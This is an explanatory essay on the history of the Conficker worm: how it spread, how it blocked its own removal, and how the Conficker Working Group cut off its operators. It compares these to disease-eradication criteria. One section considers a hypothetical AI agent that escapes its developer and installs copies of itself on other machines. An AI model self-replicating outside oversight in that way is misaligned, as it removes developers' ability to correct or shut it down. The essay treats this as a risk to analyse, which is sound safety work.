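# Conficker and the long survival of computer worms: can a replicating population be eradicated?

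## Worms, botnets and what it means to eradicate one

Conficker is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. It infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008 onwards. A month before the outbreak, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw the worm used, and within a few months of it, an industry coalition had cut the worm's operators off from most of the infected machines. Conficker survived both measures. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, describe industrial sites where it is still spreading, and their employer, the security company Dragos, still gets calls to remove it.

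### The worm and its botnet

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do things its makers never intended. Conficker exploited one in the Windows Server service, which lets computers on a network share files and printers. Other machines reach that service by remote procedure call, a standard way for a program on one computer to request work from a program on another. The service mishandled certain malformed requests, so an attacker who sent one could run code on the target and take complete control of it. On Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, the attacker did not need a password. Microsoft (2008) warned in the bulletin announcing the flaw that it might be used in a "wormable exploit", an attack that can spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything.

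Microsoft released a patch, a correction to the faulty code, on 23 October 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule. The patch changed how the Server service handles the requests. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, a reprint of Microsoft's own case study, says Microsoft hurried because a worm could exploit the flaw and attack code was already in circulation. But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked this one in January 2009. Later versions of Conficker also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, which the patch did not block.

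All this copying was meant to build a botnet, a set of infected machines (bots) that take orders from one operator. Every day each bot computed a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them. The operators could send out new instructions or code by registering just one of those addresses. Defenders who registered the addresses first could block the orders but not the copying, because the worm needed no orders to spread. Carhart and Hoff call such a worm "headless".

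Microsoft released the patch in October 2008, and the first version of the worm, Conficker A, appeared on 21 November. In late January 2009 security researchers, domain registries and Microsoft began to organise as the Conficker Working Group, which went public on 12 February and began taking the worm's addresses before the operators could. Two slips in March let the operators update part of the botnet. In April they used that part to push fake antivirus software, and then they abandoned the botnet. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) relays the journalist Mark Bowden's explanation that the criminals behind it had attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". The infected population kept growing without them, peaked around the end of 2010 and then slowly shrank. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) still put it at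 nearly a million machines after six years.

### What would count as getting rid of it

Whether the response to Conficker succeeded depends on its goal, which the Working Group never fully settled. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members. The Working Group saw its biggest success as keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure as the cleanup of infected machines. It had started without defining an end state. One member recalled a belief in February 2009 that the group only had to stall the botnet until patches and antivirus tools reached everybody. Another thought the group should never have taken on cleanup because it was impossible.

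People in public health had argued over the same words for decades. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, lists four older meanings of "eradication", which run from the extinction of a pathogen down to an end of transmission within one specified area. A workshop held in March 1997, the Dahlem Workshop, replaced them with a ladder of five terms:

| Term | Meaning | Must the effort continue? | Example |
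|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | No new infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes, to prevent its return | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No new infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
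| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in the laboratory | No | None |

Eradication differs from everything above it in the table because the work can stop. The *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, from a meeting in Atlanta in June 1998, makes the same distinction. It defines elimination as covering less than the whole world and needing continuing control measures, while eradication is global and needs none.

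*Containment* here means stopping a worm from growing or stopping its operators from using it, while infected machines remain. Medicine has no exact equivalent, because a pathogen has no operator. People who called Conficker contained were right only in the second sense. Its operators had lost most of the botnet by the spring of 2009, but the number of infected machines kept rising for more than a year. The Rendon Group cites an estimate by the antivirus company Symantec of 50,000 infections a day in May 2009, some of them reinfections.

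*Suppression* means holding the infected population at a low level by continued effort, which is roughly what Dowdle calls control. Antivirus software that deletes Conficker whenever somebody plugs in an infected drive suppresses the worm for as long as somebody maintains the software. The counterpart of elimination is a company clearing every machine on its own network and then keeping the worm out, which proved difficult. In *Conficker, Still Infecting Windows Machines a Year Later, Remains an Enigma* (Prince, 2009), Mikko Hyppönen of the security firm F-Secure describes organisations that made a huge effort to clean a large network "only to have it reinfected in hours".

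*Eradication* of a worm means that no running copy remains anywhere, so efforts against it can stop. This is stricter in one respect than Dowdle's medical definition, which counts only incidence, or new infections. That was enough for smallpox because every patient recovered or died within weeks, so soon after new infections stopped, nobody was infected. But a computer stays infected until somebody cleans or scraps it, so a worm could in principle go a year without infecting anything new and still be running on thousands of machines, any of which might start it spreading again.

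### The conditions for eradicating a disease

Dowdle argues that every infectious disease would be eradicable in theory, given the right tools. In practice, earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed, and an international task force that reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases in 1993 judged six of them eradicable. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) lists three criteria on which most sources agree, much the same as Dowdle's, and adds money and political cooperation; smallpox met all of them.

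Eradication requires an intervention that interrupts transmission. For smallpox this was a vaccine that gave lasting protection, and health workers could break a chain of infection by vaccinating the people around each case.

Eradication requires a way to find cases. Dowdle asks for tests sensitive enough to detect any level of infection that can lead to transmission, and simple enough for laboratories with very different resources to use. Smallpox cases were easy to find because the disease produced a distinctive rash that a health worker could recognise on sight.

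The agent must also have no reservoir, a place where it survives out of reach and from which it can return. Influenza does not meet this condition because it passes between humans and other species, nor does tetanus, because it occurs in the natural environment. Smallpox met it because it infected only people. Dowdle considers eradication still possible, however, if the available tools can also reach the reservoir.

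Finally, eradication needs sustained funding. Dowdle wants political commitment "from the beginning to the end", but commitment is harder to sustain once a disease has become rare, because few people still see it as a problem and each remaining case takes more work to find. Governments kept up the smallpox campaign until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977.

Conficker meets these conditions unevenly. The patch and the removal tools worked where people applied them. Detection was unusually good on the open internet because infected machines contacted the defenders' sinkhole servers about once a day. But a bot behind a firewall that blocked its outgoing traffic never appeared in the logs. Old industrial networks often block traffic in this way, and they also have the worst reservoir problem. Carhart and Hoff describe control systems that plant owners cannot patch without the vendor's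 certification and a shutdown. They also describe contractors' laptops and USB drives that bring the worm back after a cleanup.

The biggest obstacle to eradicating Conficker may have been unwillingness to pay for it. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw little risk in a botnet that nobody controlled any longer, so they did not spend money on getting their customers' machines cleaned. If that is right, containing the botnet made eradicating the worm less likely, because it took away the most visible reason to remove the remaining infections.

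Dowdle also cautions that success in one region validates a tool but doesn't show that it can work everywhere, because the region may have had good sanitation and a strong health system to begin with. The same caution applies to worms. A company with central control over its computers can patch all of them in a week, but that is little evidence that the same can be done for a home computer with an unlicensed copy of Windows or a refinery that still runs on Windows XP.

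### Running copies and stored copies

Smallpox has been eradicated as a disease, but the virus still exists. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold samples under international supervision. Frozen samples infect nobody, but the virus can escape from a laboratory. In 1978, the year after the last natural case, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox after catching it in a building where a laboratory was working with the virus.

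Conficker also exists in the collections of old worms that antivirus companies keep to build and test their scanners. Making them delete the files would do little good. A stored copy is data on a disk, and it can't look for other machines to infect until a computer executes it.

In *Would You Still Love Me If I Were a Worm?*, Douglas (2026) describes an incident from August 2026 in which a customer of the security company RADICL connected a drive, apparently a USB stick, that held a Conficker file in a folder disguised as an old Windows recycle bin. Monitoring software quarantined the file before it could run. The company's analysts looked up the file's digital fingerprint on VirusTotal, a service that compares results from many scanners, and 66 of 70 identified it as Conficker. Douglas is writing to advertise a monitoring service, so her remarks on how much worse the incident could have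 been should be discounted somewhat. Still, the copy had been on the drive for an unknown number of years and was intact.

The laboratory sample and the copy on the stick are both stored copies, but only the sample has someone looking after it. The copy on the stick could start the worm spreading again if it were plugged into an unpatched machine with Windows' old autorun feature, which starts programs from a drive automatically. Eradication therefore has to mean that no copy is running in the wild, not counting samples in collections, and it will last only if stray copies have no vulnerable machines left to run on. Nobody can find every old USB drive, so the more realistic route is for the vulnerable machines to disappear, which can take decades in industry.

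### Why the question comes up for AI

A trained AI model can also be copied. Its *weights*, the numbers that training produced, are stored in a file, and anyone who moves that file to suitable hardware can run the model there. This raises a worry about *replicating AI*, meaning an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and installs working copies of itself on further machines without human direction. The harm from an early escape would depend partly on what the copies did and partly on whether anyone could remove them. If defenders could find and shut down every running copy, the developer could repair the mistake, though not without some loss, and other developers could learn from it. Otherwise, the copies would remain even after everyone had learned the lesson, so preventing the first escape would matter much more.

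Eradicating an escaped AI model would mean that no copy was running outside anyone's control and that no stray copy of the weights was within reach of someone willing to start it again. It would not require extinction, since the developer would probably still hold the weights on its own servers, much as the two laboratories hold smallpox. Conficker stopped changing once its operators had gone, but a capable AI agent might continue to change without any operators.

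## How Conficker spread, defended itself and reinfected cleaned machines

The first version of Conficker had only one way into a machine. The second added two more, and these explain much of the worm's long survival.

### One infection from start to finish

An infected machine sent connection requests to one internet address after another, looking for Windows computers whose Server service still had the flaw. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) reports that the worm scanned its local network, returned to blocks of addresses where it had recently found victims, and tried random addresses across the internet. A bug, apparently in the worm's random number generator, kept the random search from reaching three quarters of all addresses.

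Conficker still spread fast. Aben used a network telescope, a large block of almost unused internet addresses that receives a lot of traffic from malware looking for victims. Before the outbreak, one or two thousand addresses an hour probed the telescope for the Server service. The probe Aben considered most likely to be Conficker's first arrived at 01:44 UTC on 21 November 2008. Between five and six that afternoon, 114,911 different addresses probed the telescope.

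When the worm found a vulnerable machine, it used the flaw to make that machine download a copy from the attacking machine and run it. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran of the research institute SRI International analysed versions A and B. They found that the copy ran inside a legitimate Windows process that hosts many background services, so it did not appear as a separate program. It saved itself in the Windows system folder under a random name, with a false date that matched a genuine component, and registered as a service so that Windows would start it at every boot. It then began scanning for other machines to infect.

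The worm also kept other malware from coming in the same way. Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, found that it intercepted requests to the faulty part of Windows and rejected any that looked like an attack. This filter existed only in memory, so removing the worm without patching Windows left the machine as vulnerable as before. The filter also made infected machines answer certain harmless requests differently from healthy ones, and Leder and Werner used the difference to write a scanner that could find infections across a whole network.

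Version A spread only through the flaw. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, judge that it was not very successful, mostly because so many computers already had the patch. That is true only in comparison with version B. Porras and colleagues estimated that in early 2009 about a million machines were running A and just under three million were running B.

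### What version B added

*Confounded Conficker* (Tiu, 2009), an analysis by a Microsoft researcher, dates the first sighting of version B to 29 December 2008. Version B still used the flaw, but it could also copy itself through shared folders and removable drives.

Windows computers on a business network have administrative shares, which are folders that an administrator can open from another machine. B listed the computers on the network and tried to open this share on each one, using the access rights of whoever was logged in on the infected machine and a built-in list of almost 250 common passwords. Microsoft's (2012) examples include "admin", "test" and "12345". If it got in, B copied itself across and set up a scheduled task to run the copy. The target did not need to have a software flaw, because Windows lets any administrator with the right password do these things.

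Conficker B also copied itself to every removable drive it found, together with a file that used Windows' autorun feature. When somebody plugged the drive into another computer, the AutoPlay window showed an extra option with the familiar folder icon and the words "Open folder to view files". Clicking it started the worm. Tiu calls removable drives one of the slowest ways to spread malware, but speed hardly matters for survival, because a USB stick can bring the worm to a machine with no network connection or back to an office months after a cleanup.

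Porras and colleagues suspect that the two new routes contributed a great deal to B's growth. They report that scanning traffic was fairly steady under A but took on a strong daily rhythm once B appeared, and they attribute the change to routes that depend on people, such as USB drives. This is weak evidence on its own, since Aben's telescope had recorded a consistent daily rhythm weeks before B existed. But the new routes certainly let B infect fully patched computers. Leder and Werner's scanner could detect these infections because the worm installed its filter on patched machines too.

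Many computers also remained vulnerable to the flaw. In January 2009, Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers were unpatched, based on scans of its customers' networks. *Conficker Worm* (nlidzborski, 2009), a post on the company's blog, cites scans of more than nine million internet addresses in December 2008, some of them scanned more than once. The post's headline describes machines as "still infected", but the estimate is of machines that were still vulnerable. Wolfgang Kandek, Qualys' chief technology officer, told Computerworld that the unpatched share had dropped below half after about 30 days and then fallen more slowly, reaching 30% at 80 days. Computerworld describes the sample as several hundred thousand PCs, so the two accounts may rest on different sets of scans. Both cover only organisations that paid Qualys to look for weaknesses, so they provide little information about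 home computers.

SC Magazine reported later Qualys figures that put the unpatched share at around 35% just before 1 April 2009 and about 20% afterwards. The 35% is higher than the January figure, which suggests that the samples differed, but the drop is large. Version C was due to start looking for new instructions on 1 April, and the press had covered the date heavily. Even so, some machines never get a given patch. Computerwoche's *Windows bugs never really die* gives Qualys' estimate of their share as 5% to 20% across four Windows updates from 2008.

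Businesses were often slower than households to install updates. Jeff Williams of Microsoft's malware centre told Infosecurity Magazine (*Microsoft releases SIRv7*) that Conficker hit companies considerably harder than consumers. He attributed this to consumers leaving automatic updates on, while companies scheduled their own.

### How the worm blocked its own removal

Cleanup on ordinary PCs relied on automatic updates that most owners never noticed. Windows Update downloaded and ran Microsoft's patches and its free cleaner, the Malicious Software Removal Tool. Antivirus products downloaded descriptions of new threats in much the same way. According to Tiu, Conficker B's creators knew the removal tool had succeeded against earlier malware and went to great lengths to stop it from removing their worm.

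Conficker B switched off Windows Update and the service that downloads updates in the background. It also turned off Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in protection, and the Security Center, which would have warned the user of a problem. It interfered with the lookups that turn a website's name into an internet address. If the name contained "microsoft", "symantec", "virus" or any of several dozen similar strings, the lookup failed as if the site had taken too long to answer, but other websites still worked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *MS08-067 Worm on the Loose* adds that B deleted the restore points that let a user return Windows to an earlier state.

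Each of these changes disrupted automatic repair. Microsoft could publish a better removal tool, but an infected machine would not download it and its owner would get no warning, so someone had to notice the problem on each machine and fix it by hand. Microsoft's *Protect yourself from the Conficker Worm virus* warns that an infected computer may be unable to reach Microsoft Update or download the removal tool, but the worm also blocked the website that carried this warning. AskWoody, a Windows advice site, remarked that only people without version C could get the tools recommended for removing it. Jackson (2009) reports that US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, advised disconnecting a suspect machine from the network. Somebody then had to bring the tool to it from a clean computer.

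Conficker B also protected its own file by removing almost all access permissions from it and locking it while running, so scanners had trouble reading or deleting it. Leder and Werner wrote a program that could stop the worm in memory without crashing the Windows process around it, but the copy on the disk would start again at the next boot. They added what they called a vaccine. Each version of Conficker left a marker in memory to show that it was running, and a second copy that found the marker would quit. The vaccine set the same markers whenever Windows started, so it could protect a machine from reinfection if someone installed it there.

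Version C resisted removal more aggressively. Fitzgibbon and Wood (2009) found in *Conficker.C*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, that the worm monitored running programs and shut down any whose name matched known diagnostic or removal tools. It also deleted the settings for Windows' safe mode, a stripped-down way of starting the computer for repairs.

These defences worked without orders from the operators, so infected computers kept blocking their own updates after the Working Group cut off the botnet.

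### The versions compared

eWeek's *Conficker* notes that Microsoft counted the variant B++ as a separate version and called it "C". Microsoft's *Update on Conficker.D* (2009) therefore covers the version that others call C.

| Version | First seen | Microsoft's letter | How it spread | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | A | Software flaw | The original worm |
| B | 29 December 2008 | B | Software flaw, shared folders, removable drives | Turned off updates and blocked security websites |
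| B++ | February 2009 | C | Same as B | Could take new code without the daily domain list |
| C | Early March 2009 | D | Did not spread to new machines | Peer-to-peer updates; shut down removal tools and disabled safe mode |
| E | 8 April 2009 | E | Same as B | Deleted itself from 3 May 2009 |

The dates for the later versions are less firm than those for A and B. SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) records that the institute added B++ to its analysis on 18 February and captured a copy of C on 5 March. Fitzgibbon and Wood also date C to the start of March, but the Conficker Working Group (2010) puts its release in February.

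C arrived as an update on machines the worm had already infected, and the Working Group counted nearly a million machines that received it. It no longer scanned for the flaw, guessed passwords or copied itself to USB drives. Its creators had given up spreading to new machines in favor of a more robust way to send code to the infected ones. Microsoft's later data fit this, since in three weeks of reports from 2011 or later, every detection of C was of an infection that predated the installation of Microsoft's security software on that computer.

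When version E appeared on 8 April 2009, F-Secure suggested that the worm's authors may have regretted the change. E arrived through C's peer-to-peer network and could once again spread through the flaw. Microsoft (2009) found that it could also spread through weak passwords and removable drives, as B did. E ran alongside C and was programmed to delete itself from 3 May, but it left C in place, so the machine remained infected with Conficker.

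After that date, only A, B and B++ were still infecting new machines. Companies kept finding the worm on their networks years later, mostly as B or B++, which its authors had finished by February 2009.

### How a cleaned office caught it again

Suppose technicians spend a weekend removing Conficker B from every computer in an office except one laptop in a cupboard. On Monday somebody switches the laptop on. Windows starts the worm, which scans the local network. The company's firewall stands between the office and the internet. ABC News' *Virulent Worm Exploits Missing Patches* points out that it offers little protection against an infected machine on the inside.

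Any computer that the technicians cleaned but did not patch can be reinfected through the same flaw, so AskWoody told readers to patch before removing the worm. On patched computers, the worm tries passwords instead. If the office uses the same weak administrator password everywhere, one correct guess gives the worm access to every machine. If an administrator logs in on the laptop to find out why it is slow, the worm can use that person's access to reach other machines without guessing a password. Each newly infected computer turns off its own updates and starts scanning for others, so the worm can keep spreading even if someone finds the laptop.

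A file server can also be cleaned and reinfected repeatedly without ever running the worm. Batchelder and colleagues describe a common case in which antivirus software on the server cleans a shared folder, and an infected PC with permission to write to the folder puts the worm back. The software works properly each time, but the PC remains infected.

They report that the source was often a computer in the company's backup system. Many organisations relax security on these machines to make them run faster. Backup files are usually encrypted, and the system keeps copying them back to clean servers, so a backup made during an outbreak can restart it.

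Technicians also had trouble telling a reinfection from a failed cleanup. Several organisations told Leder and Werner that cleaned computers were infected again as soon as they restarted. The removal could have missed the file on the disk or the setting that started it, or a neighbouring machine could have reinfected the computer within moments of the restart. Both look the same to a technician, but the first calls for a better removal tool and the second for a search of the rest of the network.

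To find the computer or USB stick that keeps bringing the worm back, Batchelder and colleagues suggest setting up a bait folder that every computer can write to and recording which ones put files in it. They also recommend checking the Windows log of USB devices that people have plugged in. They consider finding the source essential to getting rid of the worm.

### How it was still spreading in 2011

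Microsoft studied Conficker again because its business customers could not get rid of it. No new version had appeared for years and the old ones were well understood, yet Microsoft's products detected the worm on 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, about 100,000 more than in the previous quarter. Batchelder and colleagues analysed three weeks of reports from those products to find out how the worm was getting in. Password attacks, including those that used a logged-in user's access, made up 60% of the incidents. Exploiting the software flaw accounted for 20%, more than two years after the patch, and autorun for 6%. In the remaining 15% or so, the worm had infected the computer before the security software was installed.

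The overall figures hide a large difference between homes and businesses:

| Computers | Passwords or stolen access | Software flaw | Autorun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Windows XP | 88% | 12% | – |
| Business, Windows 7 | 100% | – | – |
| Home, Windows XP | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Home, Windows 7 | 85% | – | 15% |

In the press release for the same report, Microsoft (2012) gave a simpler split for organisations, with 92% of infections due to weak or stolen passwords and 8% to the flaw. News stories tend to repeat these figures. They roughly match the business rows above, but those rows count attempts that Microsoft's software blocked, which Microsoft calls infections in the press release. The press release figures do not apply to home computers running Windows XP, where the flaw was still the more common route.

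The data have a bias that is hard to correct, because they come only from computers that ran Microsoft's security software and whose owners had agreed to send reports. A machine on which Conficker had shut that software down would have sent nothing, and those were the machines spreading the worm. The split therefore describes how the worm attacked protected computers, and it could have been different on unprotected ones. Autorun may also look less important than it was earlier, because Microsoft restricted it on older versions of Windows in February 2011, before collecting these reports.

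Windows 7, which went on sale almost a year after the worm appeared, never had the flaw. The autorun attempts against it could not have succeeded, because it did not allow programs to start from a USB drive in that way. But the worm could still get in with a password, so a company could replace every computer it owned and remain open to Conficker if it carried over its old passwords.

Conficker's share of the threats on business computers fell by 37% between 2011 and the second half of 2012, according to *Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report (SIRv14) released* (McRee, 2013). Some of that fall may only reflect growth in other threats, since attacks through malicious websites were rising over the same period.

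## How the Conficker Working Group cut the worm off from its operators

Conficker could spread without orders, but its operators could do little with the infected machines unless they had a command channel, a route for sending them new instructions or code. In older botnets, this channel usually ran through one fixed address. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which uses the company's own name for Conficker, explains that whoever takes over that address takes over the botnet. Conficker's creators instead gave their bots a new set of addresses every day.

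### How the daily list worked

The code that computed each day's list is called a domain generation algorithm. Porras and colleagues reverse-engineered the one in version A. The bot got the date from one of six large websites, among them Google, Yahoo and Baidu. It then used the date as the starting value for a random number generator that the worm's programmers had written themselves. Such a generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, so every bot produced the same 250 names on a given day. Each name had five to eleven letters and one of five endings (.com, .net, .org, .info or .biz).

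Bots running version A went through the list every three hours. Version B used different constants, added three domain endings and checked every two hours. Its list did not overlap with A's.

The operators could run the same code to work out the list for any future date, register one name on it and put a file there for the bots to collect. Defenders had to hold all 250 names each day, or 500 for A and B together, which is 182,500 a year. If they missed only one name in 10,000, they would have about a 95% chance (0.9999^500) of covering all 500 names on a given day, but only about a 22% chance (0.9999^15,000) of covering every name for 30 days. A missed name did no harm unless the operators noticed it, but they could easily check which names on their list were still for sale.

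### Registering the names first

Anyone else who had the algorithm could predict the list just as well, and several groups of researchers had worked it out by the end of 2008. F-Secure and SRI International registered some of the names themselves to count the bots. They pointed the names at sinkholes, servers that log every machine that contacts them but send no commands.

Support Intelligence, a security company, tried to register every name on the list. By January 2009 it was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology from inside ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. Other companies began to contribute money, but the people involved recognised that the arrangement could not last, because it put the whole burden on one person. In November 2008 the security firm FireEye had used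 the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. According to the Rendon Group, FireEye held the names for about two weeks before the cost became too much, and the criminals took their botnet back.

The solution was to bring in the registries, which keep the master list of names under each ending. A registry can block a name without anyone having to buy it. Three companies, VeriSign, Neustar and Afilias, managed all five of the endings that version A used. On 3 February 2009 they met ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several researchers in Atlanta and agreed that researchers would compute the lists and the registries would block the names or point them at sinkholes. ICANN waived its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The Chinese authorities, whose .cn ending was on version B's list, agreed to help as soon as a public holiday was over. When the Working Group announced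 itself on 12 February, it already held every name for the next ten days.

Some of the names already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one address on the list for 13 March, and millions of bots trying to reach it could have slowed or shut down the airline's website. Southwest pointed the address at one of the group's sinkholes. Members had to investigate each such case and sometimes found that a site was spreading other malware. They also took down a few legitimate sites by mistake and later restored them.

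The group ran six sinkholes and pooled the data at Georgia Tech, a university that rival companies could accept as neutral. The logs recorded each bot's internet address, whether it was running Conficker A or B, and a count of the machines it had infected.

### Version C and its 50,000 names

The operators responded with version B++ four days after the group's announcement, and version C followed within weeks. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) says that from 1 April version C would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, the endings such as .com or .in (the Rendon Group counts 116). That was 200 times as many names as either earlier list contained. Most of the endings belonged to individual countries, each with its own registry and laws.

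C had a second difference that partly offset the first. Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, chosen at random, and did so once a day. A single name was therefore on a given bot's list with a probability of 500/50,000, or 1%. If the operators held *k* names on the same day, they would reach about 1 − 0.99^*k* of the bots:

| Names held by the operators on one day | Share of C bots reached |
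|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 500 | 99% |

One mistake by the defenders now mattered much less than it had with B, where a single open name could reach almost every bot that was online. But blocking 99% of the list would still leave 500 names open, and the operators could reach nearly the whole botnet by registering all of them. Symantec calculated that they could also reach a third of the bots within a month by registering one name a day. The formula above gives 26%, because it accounts for some bots getting the file twice. Both figures assume that every bot is online every day.

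Symantec suspected that the worm's creators had made the bots less active to protect their own server, which could not have coped with three million machines contacting it at once. Version A, which also contacted a fixed address on TrafficConverter.biz, had already flooded that site with requests. The site paid people to distribute fake antivirus software. KrebsOnSecurity cites an analysis of its logs by Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks, who found 83 million requests for a nonexistent page from at least 179,000 internet addresses in 12 hours, or about 1,900 requests a second.

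The Working Group had less than three weeks to recruit more than a hundred country registries. ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Others would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that with a new list of names every day, even a one-day wait for a judge could undermine the response. Still, the large majority of registries cooperated.

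Nothing happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group credits the defenders with blocking all of that day's domain names, but this is hard to reconcile with its own account of registries that thought the blocking would break their national rules. The operators may not have tried to use the list, since by then they had a better way to reach machines running Conficker C.

### How the operators got through in March

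To deliver version C to already infected machines, the operators needed a name on version B's list that the defenders had left open. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders missed one name on 10 March and another on 17 March, mostly through human error in preparing the lists, but elsewhere it counts three missed names. A third would help explain the timing, because *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) dates the first updates to the night of 4 March, before either of those dates, and traces them to the same kind of address.

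Version B's list for March contained 7,750 domain names. If the defenders missed three, they covered more than 99.9% of the list and still lost nearly a million machines. On 19 March one member wrote to the others that they had lost the battle. This was too pessimistic, because most machines running B never received the update and, as far as SRI's researchers knew, no machines running A did.

The machines that did update gained a peer-to-peer channel, which let bots pass code to one another without a central server. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) reconstructed how it worked in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*. A bot scanned the internet for other machines running C. When it found one, the two compared the version numbers of the latest program each had received, and the bot with the newer program sent it to the other. Both then offered it to every bot they connected with,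 so the operators could spread a program by giving it to a few machines.

Symantec had noticed that even if one unblocked name on the daily list reached only 1% of the bots, those could pass the program on to the rest. C used the list only as a fallback and did not consult it while it had a current program to share and its peer-to-peer service was running. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time. Whether or not they were, blocking them took up much of the group's effort in March. Porras and colleagues wrote in September that defenders still had no comparable way to block the peer-to-peer channel.

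The Conficker Working Group cut the operators off from the machines running Conficker A and B, which were most of the botnet, but never from those running C.

### Why the defenders could only listen

Every day, millions of infected machines contacted the defenders' sinkholes to request a program to run. A removal program sent in reply would not have run, because Conficker accepted only code that its operators had signed.

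Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, describe the check in versions A and B. It relied on a pair of matching numbers called keys, one private and one public. The operators prepared an update in three steps:

1. They computed a hash of the program, a 512-bit fingerprint *M* that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. They encrypted the program, using *M* as the password.
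3. They signed *M* with their private key *d* by computing *S* = *M*^*d* mod *N*, the remainder when *M*^*d* is divided by a very large number *N*. They attached the signature *S* to the encrypted program.

Each bot carried *N* and the public key *e*. It recovered the fingerprint by computing *M* = *S*^*e* mod *N*, used it to decrypt the program, and then computed the fingerprint of the result. It ran the program if the two fingerprints matched and discarded it otherwise.

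Anybody who took the worm apart could read *N* and *e* and check a signature, but making one required *d*, which presumably only the operators had. To work out *d*, the defenders would have had to split *N* into its prime factors, and nobody could do that in 2009 for numbers this large. *N* had 1,024 bits in version A and about 4,096 in version B. The peer-to-peer channel used the same kind of check with its own keys.

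Holding the addresses therefore let the defenders count the bots and keep the operators out, but they could not make the worm delete itself, as police have since done with some other malware. They were also not certain that the check would keep everyone else out. Several people told the Rendon Group that a government or a group of skilled hackers might, with enough effort, take over the botnet. One interviewee recalled work on the worm's code and encryption that would have taken at least six months. Nobody started it because they did not expect the Working Group to last that long.

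The law would have been an obstacle even if someone had found the key. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who became the group's leader, complained in a Canadian newspaper in October 2009 about laws against running a program on a computer without the owner's permission. The laws were aimed at criminals, he wrote, but they also stopped researchers and governments from releasing programs to disable malicious software. Without a removal command, somebody had to get the owners of millions of machines to clean them.

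### How the Working Group judged itself

The Rendon Group completed its study in June 2010 and published it in January 2011. It asked every interviewee the same seven questions, and most interviews lasted more than an hour. The interviewees then corrected the draft, and core members of the working group helped write the recommendations. The study is therefore well informed about what the working group did, but it is close to a self-assessment. The listed interviewees include registries, security companies and researchers, but no internet providers or owners of infected networks.

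All but one of the interviewees thought the group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and keeping its author from using the botnet for a major attack. The evidence of success is good for A and B, because the study reports no update that reached them after March 2009. The evidence that the group prevented a major attack is weaker, because the operators could still send code to nearly a million machines running C and did very little with them. According to the study, the worm's author did not seem to have tried very hard, and interviewees believed that a determined one would have found another gap in the lists.

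Members judged the cleanup much more harshly. Those who regarded it as a goal called the result an "absolute failure" or "barely even touched". Cleanup was not a central aim at the start, and the group began serious work on it only after 1 April, without the authority or money to do much. Members contacted internet providers through people they knew and had no common plan. One interviewee also said incentives were a problem, because a company could earn money by cleaning up a particular provider's network but nobody would pay to clean up the whole internet. Some countries later set up national centres for this work.

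The members disagreed about whether a full cleanup had ever been possible. One thought it was not. Others wished they had started cleanup at the beginning and approached the providers systematically, although they admitted that they had few methods available. The Rendon Group suggests that total cleanup may not have been realistic, and that defenders should count a threat as beaten once they can manage it without exhausting themselves. But the Working Group made no serious attempt at cleanup when it had the most people and public attention, so its experience is poor evidence that such an attempt would have failed.

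Because the group had given up on cleanup, the blocking also had no set end. The operators could regain control of machines running version A or B whenever the defenders stopped holding the domain names. Members had been asking since February 2009 how long they would have to continue, and never settled on an answer. Nearly all the country registries agreed to keep going until the end of that year, and some then refused to keep blocking version C's names. By the time of the study, the defenders had blocked several million names.

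Most of the people doing this work were volunteers with other jobs, and several described burnout. It also drew them away from other threats. "One reason Zeus got so big was we were all working on Conficker," said one interviewee, referring to a program that criminals used to rob bank accounts.

### What became of the operators

In April 2009, the operators sent machines running version C a new version, E, which installed two money-making programs. KrebsOnSecurity identifies them as Waledac, a separate worm that stole data and sent spam, and Spyware Protect 2009, scareware that frightened people into paying for a fake antivirus product. Because somebody else had written Waledac and version E deleted itself after less than four weeks, some researchers suspected that the operators had rented out the botnet. The Rendon Group found no sign that the operators sent the botnet anything afterwards.

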